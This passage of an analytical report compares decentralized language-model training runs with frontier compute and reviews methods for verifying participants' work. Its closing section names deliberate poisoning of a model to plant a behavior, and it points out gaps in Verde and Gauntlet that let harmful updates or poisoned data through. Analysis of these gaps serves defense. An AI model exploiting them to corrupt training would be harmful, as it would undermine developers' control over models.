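Epoch AI cautions, however, that many of the methods are untested at scale or in combination. Covenant AI's run supports Epoch AI's optimism about bandwidth, since its model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1 and each exchange took much less time. But its participants had data-center chips and, if the reported times are right, connections far faster than most homes have. For graphics cards in people's homes, the best evidence is still the training of a model with 8.6 billion parameters, in which a company's own machines ran both ends of the pipeline.

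## Language models trained over the internet so far

Few groups have trained a large language model on machines that belong to other people, and most of their models date from late 2024 or later. The comparison below covers the four main pre-training runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
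|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72.7 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text (tokens) | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Computing (FLOP) | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Who could join | Approved participants | Approved participants | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware |
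| Hardware per participant | Eight H100s | — | Eight B200s | One card with at least 24 GB of memory |
| Participants at once | Up to 14 | — | 16.9 on average, at most 20 | About 60, plus 44 machines of Pluralis's own |
| Efficiency | 82% of time spent computing | — | 94.5% of time spent computing | 63% of a data center's throughput |
| MMLU score | 32.7% | 24.2% | 67.1% | — |

The computing row is 6 × parameters × tokens. Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating the gradient takes four more operations per parameter. The formula is approximate. Pluralis measured 3.08 × 10²² FLOP for its run, about a fifth more than the formula gives.

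### The volunteer run of 2021

Michael Diskin and colleagues had already trained a much smaller language model with a community of volunteers in 2021. According to Long and colleagues, the volunteers' consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a job that would have taken eight Nvidia V100 chips more than three months. The volunteers' hardware therefore did the work of at least 33 V100s.

The organizers approved everyone beforehand and assumed that every gradient was correct. Each machine also held a full copy of the model.

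### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B

INTELLECT-1 was much larger, but it ran on data-center servers. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported during the run that users could contribute only by renting H100s selected by Prime Intellect, through the company's platform, at around $20 per hour. Contributors therefore gave money rather than spare hardware. The run showed that servers in different places could train one model together, but it didn't add to the chips available outside the data-center supply, because the rented H100s were already part of it.

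Covenant AI later gave INTELLECT-1 and several other models the same seven tests. INTELLECT-1 scored lower than Meta's Llama 2 7B on all seven, but it had been trained with about 70% as much computing and half as much text. Epoch AI compared INTELLECT-1 with a closer match, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, and rated the two about equal. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B is a company model from around the same time that took a similar amount of computing to train. Epoch AI cites this result as a sign that training over the internet lowers quality only modestly. However, the Qwen model is much cheaper to run because it has less than a sixth as many parameters.

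Nous Research's Consilience 40B used nearly five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests. It did no better than guessing on MMLU. Its participants exchanged updates at every step but sent very little each time. Nous Research says the method still works when participants send only the plus or minus sign of each selected value, which makes the messages less than a third as large.

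The test scores probably understate Consilience's ability. *Covenant-72B* describes the run as ongoing and tests a saved copy from the run's first stage. Developers usually finish training with smaller updates and better text, and when Covenant AI did this with its own model, scores on the harder tests rose. Consilience also learned partly from code and text in other languages, but the English exams don't test coding or other languages. These reasons may not explain the whole gap, and the scores can't show how much of it came from the training method.

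### INTELLECT-2, and INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster

Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-2, came from the reinforcement-learning run with more than 800 nodes. The run started from QwQ-32B, an open model that Alibaba had already trained. INTELLECT-2's test scores therefore mainly reflect Alibaba's training, and only the improvement over QwQ-32B is evidence for pooled computing.

Prime Intellect used one central cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project that also combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks INTELLECT-3's success "paves the way" for larger decentralized runs, presumably because the same asynchronous method works in both settings. But using a cluster is awkward for the movement, since few companies know more than Prime Intellect about training over the internet.

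Companies probably train models in a cluster because it is faster and simpler. A cluster has fast connections and identical chips, and nobody has to check strangers' work. A company that can afford to rent one has little practical reason to spread training across the internet, unless the cluster is too small or the company wants to show that training over the internet can work.

### Covenant-72B

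Covenant AI's run is the largest of the four in both parameters and computing. At least 70 different participant IDs contributed to the model. *Covenant-72B* calls this the minimum number of participants, because an ID can pass from one owner to another. But one owner could hold several IDs, so the number of people or firms may be lower.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but only 16.9 updates went into the model. Covenant AI capped the number used per round at 20 and kept some participants in reserve to immediately replace any that dropped out. Its software also rejected updates that looked poor or copied. More than 20 participants were usually at work, yet the average stayed below the cap, so these checks must have rejected a fair number of updates.

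About 31% of the submitted updates therefore went unused. The 94.5% efficiency figure doesn't include this waste, because it measures only the share of time a participant's chips spent computing instead of waiting for data.

Covenant AI also had to adjust the training during the run. Participation was lower than planned, so each step covered less text and the model needed more steps. For 13,500 steps around the middle of the run, Covenant AI stopped reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Much later the model stopped improving, and the team had to shrink the combined updates by about a third.

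Covenant AI mainly compares its model with K2, from the research project LLM360, and Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Both were trained on ordinary clusters.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
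| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| OpenBookQA (applying science facts) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| Average | 69.6% | 69.3% | 71.3% |

Covenant AI's model matched K2's average score with 12% less computing. It beat Llama 2 70B on only two of the seven tests, but its average score was within two points of Llama's with 43% less computing. These results suggest that training over the internet did not seriously harm the model.

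But Covenant AI had better training text than Meta did in 2023. It used DCLM, a web dataset from 2024, and ended training with about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material that included instructions, code and mathematics. *Covenant-72B* suggests that differences in data and training recipes explain why its model fell behind on some tests, but they could also explain why it came out ahead on others. Only an ordinary training run on the same data could show whether they do.

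Comparisons with earlier internet-trained models are even less informative about the method. Covenant AI's model does far better than INTELLECT-1, but it used eight times as much computing. A score near Llama 2's also doesn't show how the model compares with the open models people could download in 2026.

Covenant AI also made a chat version, but did the extra training outside the network. The chat version scored 64.7% on following instructions, compared with 45.5% for K2's chat version, but 63.9% on grade-school mathematics, compared with K2's 79.0%. Neither result is good evidence about pooled training, because so much depends on that final stage.

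### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters in an earlier public run in 2025. Its larger run lasted 40 days, from May 14 to June 23, 2026. Only Pluralis's own machines took part in the first 5,000 of its 60,000 steps. Over the rest of the run, 330 contributor nodes joined.

More people wanted to help than Pluralis could accommodate. It admitted about 60 contributors at a time and reached that limit within two days. Avraham and colleagues counted requests to join from 612 different computers or networks, identified by internet address. Only 208 of these ever got in, typically after a wait of almost six hours. Pluralis could probably have found several times as many contributors if its system had been able to take them.

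Each extra machine also made coordination harder. The machines find one another through a directory spread across all of them. When outsiders first joined, lookups took about ten times as long as before, though the delays later stabilized.

Pluralis recorded 669 joins and 607 departures, counting a machine again each time it came back. About 61 contributors were connected at a time over roughly five weeks, so the average stay lasted about three days. A newcomer spent about the first five and a half hours, or about 7% of the average stay, only receiving updated weights. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once. The model got slightly worse, then recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

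This is much better evidence of tolerance for churn than Covenant AI's run, which had far fewer participants. But the contributors were less like ordinary households than the phrase "consumer GPUs" suggests:

- The consumer cards RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 made up 55% of the 330 nodes. The rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-center card.
- The 4090 and 5090 together fell from about 49% of the connected machines in late May to about 40% in late June. By then the L40S was the most common card.
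- The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Home computers typically have 16 to 64.
- Half the contributors had a network delay of 28 milliseconds or less. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip that short limits the distance to about 2,800 kilometers.

Many of these machines were probably servers, perhaps rented, rather than home gaming computers. Contributors needed a powerful graphics card and 80 gigabytes of memory, which excluded most homes.

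### How much of the work Pluralis did itself

Pluralis ran the first and last stages and kept four machines in each of the five middle stages, alongside about 12 from contributors. Avraham and colleagues report each stage's rated speed and the share of it that went into useful arithmetic, which can be used to estimate how much of the work Pluralis and the contributors each did.

| Machines | Number | Rated speed (petaFLOP/s) | Share of rated speed | Share of work done |
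|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis, first and last stages | 24 | 12.1 | 30% | 44% |
| Pluralis, middle stages | 20 | about 10.1 | about 25% | about 20% |
| Contributors, middle stages | about 60 | about 17.6 | about 44% | about 35% |

The figures for the middle stages assume that Pluralis used the same type of card throughout and that its machines in those stages ran at the same fraction of their rated speed as the outside contributors' machines. On these assumptions, the contributors supplied more than half of the machines but only about a third of the work. Their share of the work over the whole run was slightly lower, about 32%, because Pluralis worked alone at the start.

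Pluralis's machines in the first and last stages turned 36% to 39% of their rated speed into useful work, compared with 19% to 22% for the contributors' machines in the middle stages. The system's overall throughput, 63% of a data center's, therefore overstates how well the contributors' part performed. The gap was partly intentional, because Pluralis kept more machines in the middle stages than it needed in case people left.

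In another respect, the 63% is slightly too low. It compares tokens processed per unit of rated speed, but Pluralis's model has 8.6 billion parameters and so needs more arithmetic per token than the data-center baseline, a Llama model with 8 billion. Adjusting for this raises the figure to about 68%.

Avraham and colleagues judged the finished model by its error on the training text because they wanted to match centralized training, not to build the best possible model. The reference run in an ordinary cluster did slightly better, but it covered only the first 27,000 steps.

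The final error probably also understates what the network could have achieved. Pluralis had set the learning rate to fall gradually over 154,900 steps, enough for about 1.3 trillion tokens, but stopped after 60,000 steps, when the rate was still about 63% of its peak. Lowering the rate further usually improves a model noticeably with relatively little extra computation.

### The choice between size and access

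Covenant AI and Pluralis both call their runs permissionless, but they were open to very different groups. Covenant AI's participants needed a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars. Pluralis accepted participants with a single graphics card, but its run used only about a twentieth as much computing as Covenant AI's, and the part that outsiders contributed was about a sixtieth of Covenant AI's total.

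How well each system used its chips explains little of this difference. In each 20-minute round, a Covenant AI participant processed about 11.8 million tokens. Nvidia rates its eight B200s at a combined 18 petaFLOP/s or so, which means the arithmetic for those tokens used about 22% of what the chips could theoretically have done in that time, including the 70 seconds spent exchanging data. The same calculation gives about 22% for Pluralis and 32% for its data-center baseline. If Covenant AI's unused updates count as waste, its figure drops to about 16%.

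These percentages measure arithmetic, not how much a model learns from it, so they can't show which training method is better. They do suggest that the Pluralis run was so small mainly because it had far less hardware, rather than because its connections were slower. At the speed its contributors achieved, about 1,100 similar machines would need 100 days to do as much arithmetic as Covenant AI's run. That is 18 times as many contributors as Pluralis admitted at once, and nobody has shown that its system would work with that many.

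Covenant AI avoided most of the coordination problem by having only about 20 participants, each with a lot of hardware.

### Contests, relays and CrowdGPT

After Covenant AI left Bittensor, a developer known as Const rebuilt the part of the network that Covenant AI had used and named it Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* quotes Const as promising, "We are going to train 1 Trillion," meaning a trillion parameters. A contest on Teutonic that August produced a model with 10 billion parameters.

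Participants in the contest trained models separately instead of combining their machines. Each took the current best model, trained it further and entered the result in a duel against the original. If the new model predicted text better by a statistically reliable margin, it became the new "king" and the starting point for everyone else. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* (2026), 2,163 duels over 70 days produced 203 new kings.

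This avoids the problem of slow connections almost completely, because participants only need to exchange finished models. But their work isn't combined, so if ten people improve the same king at the same time, at most one result becomes the next starting point. More than nine out of ten duels ended without a new king. A winning model also wasn't always the best so far, since Dendrite Holdings chose king number 191 as the best even though about a dozen more followed.

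At a much smaller scale, *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a model that contributors trained in turns. One person downloaded the model, trained it for a while and uploaded it for the next. A lock prevented two people from training the same stretch, since the second upload would have erased a day of the first person's work. The group completed 20,000 updates on about 5.2 billion tokens. Taking turns lets people share the cost, but training can't go faster than one machine allows.

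CrowdGPT, a community project launched in 2026, aims to have many people train one model together. Its model, *Crowd-v1*, has about 658 million parameters and a license that lets anyone use or change it. In the first release, the parameters were random numbers, meant as a common starting point for volunteers' computers, so the model could not yet write a coherent sentence. People downloaded it 712 times in one month, but the downloads don't show whether anyone contributed to the training.

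A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 13 billion tokens for CrowdGPT's model. That would take about 5.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one nine-thousandth of the compute used in Covenant AI's run. A single L40S GPU running at 30% of its rated speed could finish in less than six days. The model is therefore a reasonable test of CrowdGPT's software, but it is small enough to train without distributing the work across many computers.

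## How much compute could be pooled, and how much the frontier uses

Covenant AI's run needed only about 20 servers at a time, so pooled networks have plenty of room to grow. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs used about one-thousandth as much compute as the largest company models, such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that the largest pooled runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold per year, while frontier runs were growing about 5-fold per year.

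If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 4 each year (20 ÷ 5). A 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years, since 4⁵ = 1,024. Epoch AI's estimate of five and a half years fits a gap of about 2,000-fold. That is close to the roughly 1,700-fold gap between Consilience 40B and Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Either way, pooled runs would not catch up with the frontier until about 2031, even on optimistic assumptions. Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long, because pooled networks would run out of machines.

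### Where the trend would lead

After five more years of 5-fold growth, a frontier run would take about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. To match it in 100 days, a pooled network would need the equivalent of about 300 million Nvidia H100s, each running at 30% of its rated speed. That is 15 times all the AI computing power that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. The leading developers would also struggle to buy that many chips, but they have far more money than a pooled network would.

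Epoch AI thinks pooled networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, which would allow training runs 50 to 5,000 times larger if they also took longer. It concludes that the current growth of 20-fold per year could last three to six years. That seems too long, because at that rate a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Frontier runs would also keep growing, so when pooled runs reached their limit, they would still be about 20 times smaller than frontier runs in the best case and 160 times smaller in the worst.

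The 20-fold rate also started from a very small base. A 600,000-fold rise to the size of the 2025 runs implies a starting point of at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 can do in half an hour. A few servers were enough to grow from there, but growing another 20-fold from Covenant AI's run would take hundreds of expensive ones.

Growth seems to have slowed. Covenant AI's run was only eight times the size of INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, whereas two years of 20-fold annual growth would have produced a run 400 times the size. If Covenant AI still holds the record, pooled runs have grown less than 3-fold per year since INTELLECT-1, more slowly than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one rich sponsor could change it, but the next run would have to be 50 times the size of Covenant AI's to return to the earlier trend.

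### The frontier at the end of 2026

Grok 4, from mid-2025, still has the largest training run of any model for which Epoch AI has published an estimate. Developers now disclose little about their runs, so the size of their data centers is a better guide to what they can train. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The current leader is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which SpaceXAI owns. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts it at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, a count of chips weighted by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 is rated at 1.98 petaFLOP/s in that format. With the 30% efficiency that Epoch AI assumed in its December review, the site could deliver:

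- 1.112 million × 1.98 petaFLOP/s × 30% ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s
- Over 100 days: about 5.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That would be 11 times as large as Grok 4's training run and about 12,000 times as large as Covenant AI's. Fivefold annual growth since Grok 4 would give a similar figure, about 5 × 10²⁷.

The largest finished runs are probably smaller than this, because Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use Colossus 2, and developers need chips for experiments and serving customers. But a developer can link several sites for a larger run. A fair range for the gap between pooled and frontier runs is therefore 1,000-fold, based on the last well-documented frontier run, to about 10,000-fold, based on what the largest site could do.

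Colossus 2 is not much of an outlier. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 1.019 million H100-equivalents and the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 818,000. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Templar, the network that trained Covenant AI's model, ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta was about 300 times faster, at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Colossus 2 would be about 700 times faster than Templar.

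But Epoch AI's figure for Templar looks much too high. At that speed, Covenant AI would have finished its run in six days. The amount of text per round and the length of each round imply about 80 days, for an average of roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Epoch AI's figure is close to the combined rated speed of the 24 or so participating servers for 8-bit arithmetic, so it may be the chips' theoretical maximum. Colossus 2 is nearly 10,000 times faster than Templar's estimated average.

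### Folding@home at its peak

The lowest of Epoch AI's upper estimates for pooled compute is based on Folding@home, whose volunteers supplied 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s during a surge in 2020. Running at that speed for 100 days would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 44 times the compute used in Covenant AI's training run and about as much as GPT-4's. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center at the time could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs per month, and expected Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026.

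The comparison favors volunteers in some ways. It uses Folding@home's peak speed, and at the project's October 2025 speed, 100 days of work would come to less than half of Covenant AI's run. The peak is also a converted figure, and the conversion roughly doubled the 2025 figure. Some of the peak came from CPU cores, which are of little use for training a large language model.

In another way, the comparison understates what volunteers could supply today, because Folding@home's hardware was from 2020 or earlier and was simulating proteins. Today's better graphics cards are much faster at the low-precision arithmetic used in training. The outside machines in Pluralis's run averaged about 50 trillion useful FLOP/s each. If all 280,000 graphics chips from the surge matched that average, they would deliver 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about six times Folding@home's peak, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.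 That is still about a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4, before accounting for the efficiency lost by spreading training over many nodes.

### Equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's

The Bitcoin ceiling is an estimate of what a network could do if it attracted as much investment as Bitcoin mining. Epoch AI took a cost of $30 million per exahash per second (a billion billion guesses at Bitcoin's puzzle each second) from IREN, a listed mining company. The whole Bitcoin network was running at about 943 exahashes per second, so replacing its equipment would cost roughly $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion. It estimates that $30 billion would buy a one-gigawatt AI site capable of a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

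Current costs give a slightly higher figure. Colossus 2 cost an estimated $35.8 billion. At the same cost per H100-equivalent, $30 billion would buy about 930,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. A training network with Bitcoin's money could nearly match the largest site in the world today, but Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.824 million H100-equivalents in early 2027, at a total cost of $58 billion.

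Money is a fairer measure than electricity, which Long uses, because everyone would have to buy new hardware. Bitcoin looks much bigger when measured by electricity, since the miners' 17 gigawatts is nearly 18 times the power capacity of Colossus 2's computers. But AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines, and filling 17 gigawatts with AI chips would cost around $640 billion at Colossus 2's prices.

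Bitcoin shows that strangers will invest tens of billions of dollars in a network nobody owns, but they do it because the network pays them in coins they can sell at once. Someone who contributes to a training run has to hope that the model will be good and that customers will pay for it. Mining machines also need to exchange very little data, so a mine with cheap power and a poor internet connection is still profitable. A training network that grew this way would probably consist largely of companies like IREN with their own large sites. That might reduce the hyperscalers' power, but households would not have much of a role.

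### The world's AI chips

The world's whole stock of AI chips sets by far the highest ceiling on how much compute could be pooled. Epoch AI's December review put it at 15.7 million H100-equivalents and suggested that much of it could be idle for long periods. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025 and that perhaps 16 million of those were running.

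Computing capacity has grown since then, rising 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the whole stock grew at that rate, it reached around 40 million H100-equivalents by autumn 2026, and a pooled network would need less than 3% of it to match Colossus 2.

Data centers do have some unused capacity. Epoch AI says they typically use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. But other customers and services need many of the chips that the five leading developers don't use.

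Anyone with idle chips can also rent them out. The hourly price of renting a graphics chip rose about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from a competitor for up to $15 billion per year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leaders at most major AI companies want more chips than they can get. A network that paid contributors in shares of an unfinished model would have to outbid these companies for idle chips.

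Ownership is an even bigger problem. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. Hyperscalers held 71% of that computing worldwide at the end of 2025, which left about 6 million H100-equivalents for everyone else. A network would have needed nearly a fifth of those to match Colossus 2. It could reach the frontier much more easily by using hyperscalers' chips, but it would then depend on the companies it was meant to counterbalance.

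The supply outside the leading developers may also shrink. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, grow a third faster than the total each year, and reach about 80% within five years.

### A quarter of suitable American homes

Home computers avoid the ownership problem. The estimate below of how much compute they could supply uses the requirements and measured speeds of Pluralis's run, which accepted graphics cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. The share of homes with such a card and the hours the cards would run are assumptions.

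| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| US households | about 130 million |
| One in 50 has a suitable card (assumed) | 2.6 million |
| A quarter of those join | 650,000 |
| Each runs for half the day (assumed) | 325,000 running on average |
| Useful speed per machine, as in Pluralis's run | 50 trillion FLOP/s |
| Combined useful speed | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Total over 100 days | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| After the penalty for extra copies | about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

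The speed per machine already includes losses from slow connections and waiting. If each copy of the model were split across 100 machines, the network would hold 3,250 copies, and Epoch AI's rule for separately trained copies implies a penalty factor of nearly 5. This last step is a rougher estimate because nobody has measured the penalty for a split model on this scale.

The result equals about 60 of Covenant AI's runs, which would be a large advance for pooled computing, but it is only about a seventeenth of the compute used for Grok 4 and a two-hundredth of what Colossus 2 could do in the same time. At 450 watts each, the rating of an RTX 4090, the cards would draw about 146 megawatts. At 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, their owners would pay around $63 million for electricity, or about $97 per household.

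Most of the assumptions are generous. The network would have more than twice as many graphics cards as Folding@home had worldwide at its peak, all in one country. Many of the computers would have too little ordinary memory for Pluralis's system. 325,000 machines is about 3,000 times as many as Pluralis had running at once.

Participation matters most. If suitable American homes joined at the rate BOINC achieved in 2011, about 0.05%, there would be 1,300 machines instead of 650,000. Before any penalty, those machines would do only about 60% as much work as Covenant AI's run.

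Software that could use smaller cards would increase the available compute. Suppose one household in five had a usable card, with each card 40% as fast as those in Pluralis's run. The total before penalties would rise fourfold, to about 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the compute used to train Grok 4. But smaller cards can hold less of the model, so each piece of text would have to cross the internet more often.

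Calculating how many machines would be needed avoids guessing how many homes own a good graphics card. Matching 100 days of Colossus 2 would take about 13 million of these machines running nonstop, even with no penalty for extra copies. If they ran for half the day, it would take 26 million, or one for every five American homes.

### Which assumptions matter

The date of any catch-up depends on how fast each side grows and on today's gap:

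| Pooled growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | Years to close a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 3-fold | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 20-fold | 4-fold | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 20-fold | 6-fold | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 10 | 13 |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | never | never |

Epoch AI's 90% confidence range for past frontier growth is 4- to 6-fold per year, and moving within it changes the catch-up date by only about a year. Growth could fall below that range. The doubling time for the largest data center is equivalent to about 3.3-fold growth per year, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of past scaling to longer training runs, a trend that may end after 2027. Counting from December 2026, though, only the first row with the smaller gap shows pooled compute catching up before the end of 2030.

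The growth rate of pooled runs matters much more. If they grow 10-fold per year, the wait for them to catch up with the frontier doubles, and if they grow at the pace since INTELLECT-1, the gap widens. A pooled network could train for 300 days instead of 100, but that would only triple the total compute, and the model would be competing with newer ones by the time it finished.

Cheaper chips don't help much either. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, so a fixed $30 billion would buy twice as much compute by mid-2029. If frontier training runs keep growing 5-fold per year, they will be more than 50 times larger by then. To keep up, pooled networks would need investment that grows nearly as fast as the companies' own.

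## Whether strangers' work can be trusted

A company that trains a model in its own data center has no reason to suspect the owner of the chips. A pooled network does, and the more machines it attracts, the less its organizers know about the people behind them. They have four separate problems:

1. Faulty or faked results: a machine makes mistakes, or its owner skips the work and claims the reward anyway.
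2. Deliberate corruption: a participant sends results meant to ruin the model or plant a behavior in it.
3. One actor posing as many, which can make a small minority look like a majority.
4. Harm to the volunteers, who run someone else's program on their own computers.

A defense against one of these threats often doesn't stop the others. Checking a participant's arithmetic catches someone who skipped the work, but not someone who did the work correctly on text chosen to corrupt the model.

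### Doing the work twice

BOINC's usual protection against wrong answers is to repeat the work:

1. The server sends the same task to two computers, normally with different owners.
2. When both have answered, a program compares the results.
3. If they agree, the server accepts the result and gives both volunteers credit. If they don't, it sends out more copies until enough of them agree.

Running each task on two computers and comparing the results catches most accidental errors, since two faulty computers rarely make the same mistake. But it uses at least half of the donated computing. If every BOINC project checked every task this way, the network's total speed of 15.2 petaFLOP/s would yield at most 7.6 petaFLOP/s of distinct work.

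BOINC can also relax the checks for machines with a good record. It counts each computer's consecutive correct results with a given program. Above a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that computer's tasks, and the share falls toward zero as the count grows. If it duplicates one task in 20, checking adds 5% to the work instead of 100%. Someone who built up a good record and then faked ten tasks would go undetected about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), so this method suits projects where a few wrong answers do little harm.

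### Why honest machines disagree

This method works poorly for AI training, because two machines can do the same work correctly and get different answers. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. Working from the right, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

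Real chips keep more digits, but different chips add numbers in different orders. Their results therefore differ slightly, and the differences build up over a long training run. BOINC projects with this problem accept small discrepancies or send both copies of a task to the same type of computer. In a training run, the organizers might have to accept discrepancies large enough to hide cheating.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe a way around this from the startup Gensyn. Their software makes every chip do its sums in the same order, so honest machines get identical results. Two providers then do the same job, and a referee with little computing power settles any dispute:

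1. Both providers save fingerprints of the model at intervals during training. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if any number in the model changes.
2. If the final fingerprints differ, the referee finds the first interval in which the two runs parted. The providers repeat that interval with more frequent fingerprints, until they have narrowed the dispute to a single training step.
3. They compare fingerprints for every operation within that step and find the first one that gave different outputs from the same inputs.
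4. The referee carries out that one operation and rejects whichever provider got it wrong.

Verde needs only one honest provider, whereas a majority vote works only if most providers are honest. To settle a dispute, the providers repeat less than 6% of the training when there are 20 fingerprints at each level.

The fixed order of operations adds about 60% to the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100. Because two providers have to do the work, the total is about 3.2 times the original compute (2 × 1.6). With a mathematical proof of correct work, a second provider would be unnecessary, but Arun and colleagues estimate that the proof would take at least 10,000 times as much compute as the work itself.

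Verde therefore needs comparatively little compute, but a network with a thousandth of the frontier's compute can hardly spare two-thirds of it for checking. It could check a random sample instead. Even then, Verde fails if both providers secretly belong to the same person. It also shows only that a provider followed the instructions, so it can't detect poisoned training data that everyone received.

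### Checking generated text

Text generated for reinforcement learning is much cheaper to check. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, present a method from Prime Intellect that works like this:

1. While a machine generates text, it looks at the activations in the model's last layer. After every 32 tokens, it keeps the 128 largest values and their positions.
2. It packs these into a proof of 258 bytes and sends it with the text. The full activations would take up about 1,000 times as much space.
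3. The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the largest values with those in the proof.

Rounding mostly disturbs small values, so the largest ones stay nearly the same from one type of chip to another, and the checker allows for slight differences. In tests on three models, the method detected every use of a different model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms.

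Checking is fast because a chip can process a finished text all at once instead of token by token. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) says checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. It also describes checking only a random sample and penalizing anyone who fails. If the checker examines one batch in 20, the penalty has to be more than 19 times what a cheat gains from each faked batch that goes undetected to make cheating unprofitable. This deters people who want money, but a saboteur may be willing to accept the penalty.

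The activations also don't prove that the model wrote the text, because anyone could feed it text from elsewhere and get valid activations. The INTELLECT-2 validators therefore ran separate checks on how the machine had selected words and on whether the data made sense.

### Gauntlet: judging updates by their effect

For pre-training, Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet, which measures whether participants' updates improve the model rather than checking that they did exactly the prescribed calculation. This leaves participants free to process extra data or find better settings.

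Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, set out the method. A program called a validator scores an update Δ by testing it on a small random sample of text, D:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

L is the model's error, θ its current parameters and β a small number that keeps the trial step short. A positive score means that the update lowered the error. The rest of the system builds on this test:

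1. Scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator ranks a few participants at a time and keeps a running rating for each, much like a chess rating.
2. Every participant receives an assigned portion of the training data. The validator checks whether the update helps more on that portion than on other text. It should if the participant really trained on it. A copied update shows no such advantage.
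3. Quick tests look for updates that are late, in the wrong format or based on an outdated model. Each failure multiplies part of the participant's score by 0.75, so five in a row leave less than a quarter of it.
4. The updates of the best-rated participants go into the average. In the 72-billion-parameter run, the system first scaled each one relative to the median size, so that nobody could dominate by sending enormous numbers.

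The validator can't test every update. In an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, it compared five participants per round while 15 updates went into the model, so at least ten went in without a test of their effect in that round. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a bad update can get in before its sender's rating falls. The size limit reduces the damage from any one update, but it doesn't stop someone from sending slightly harmful ones in every round.

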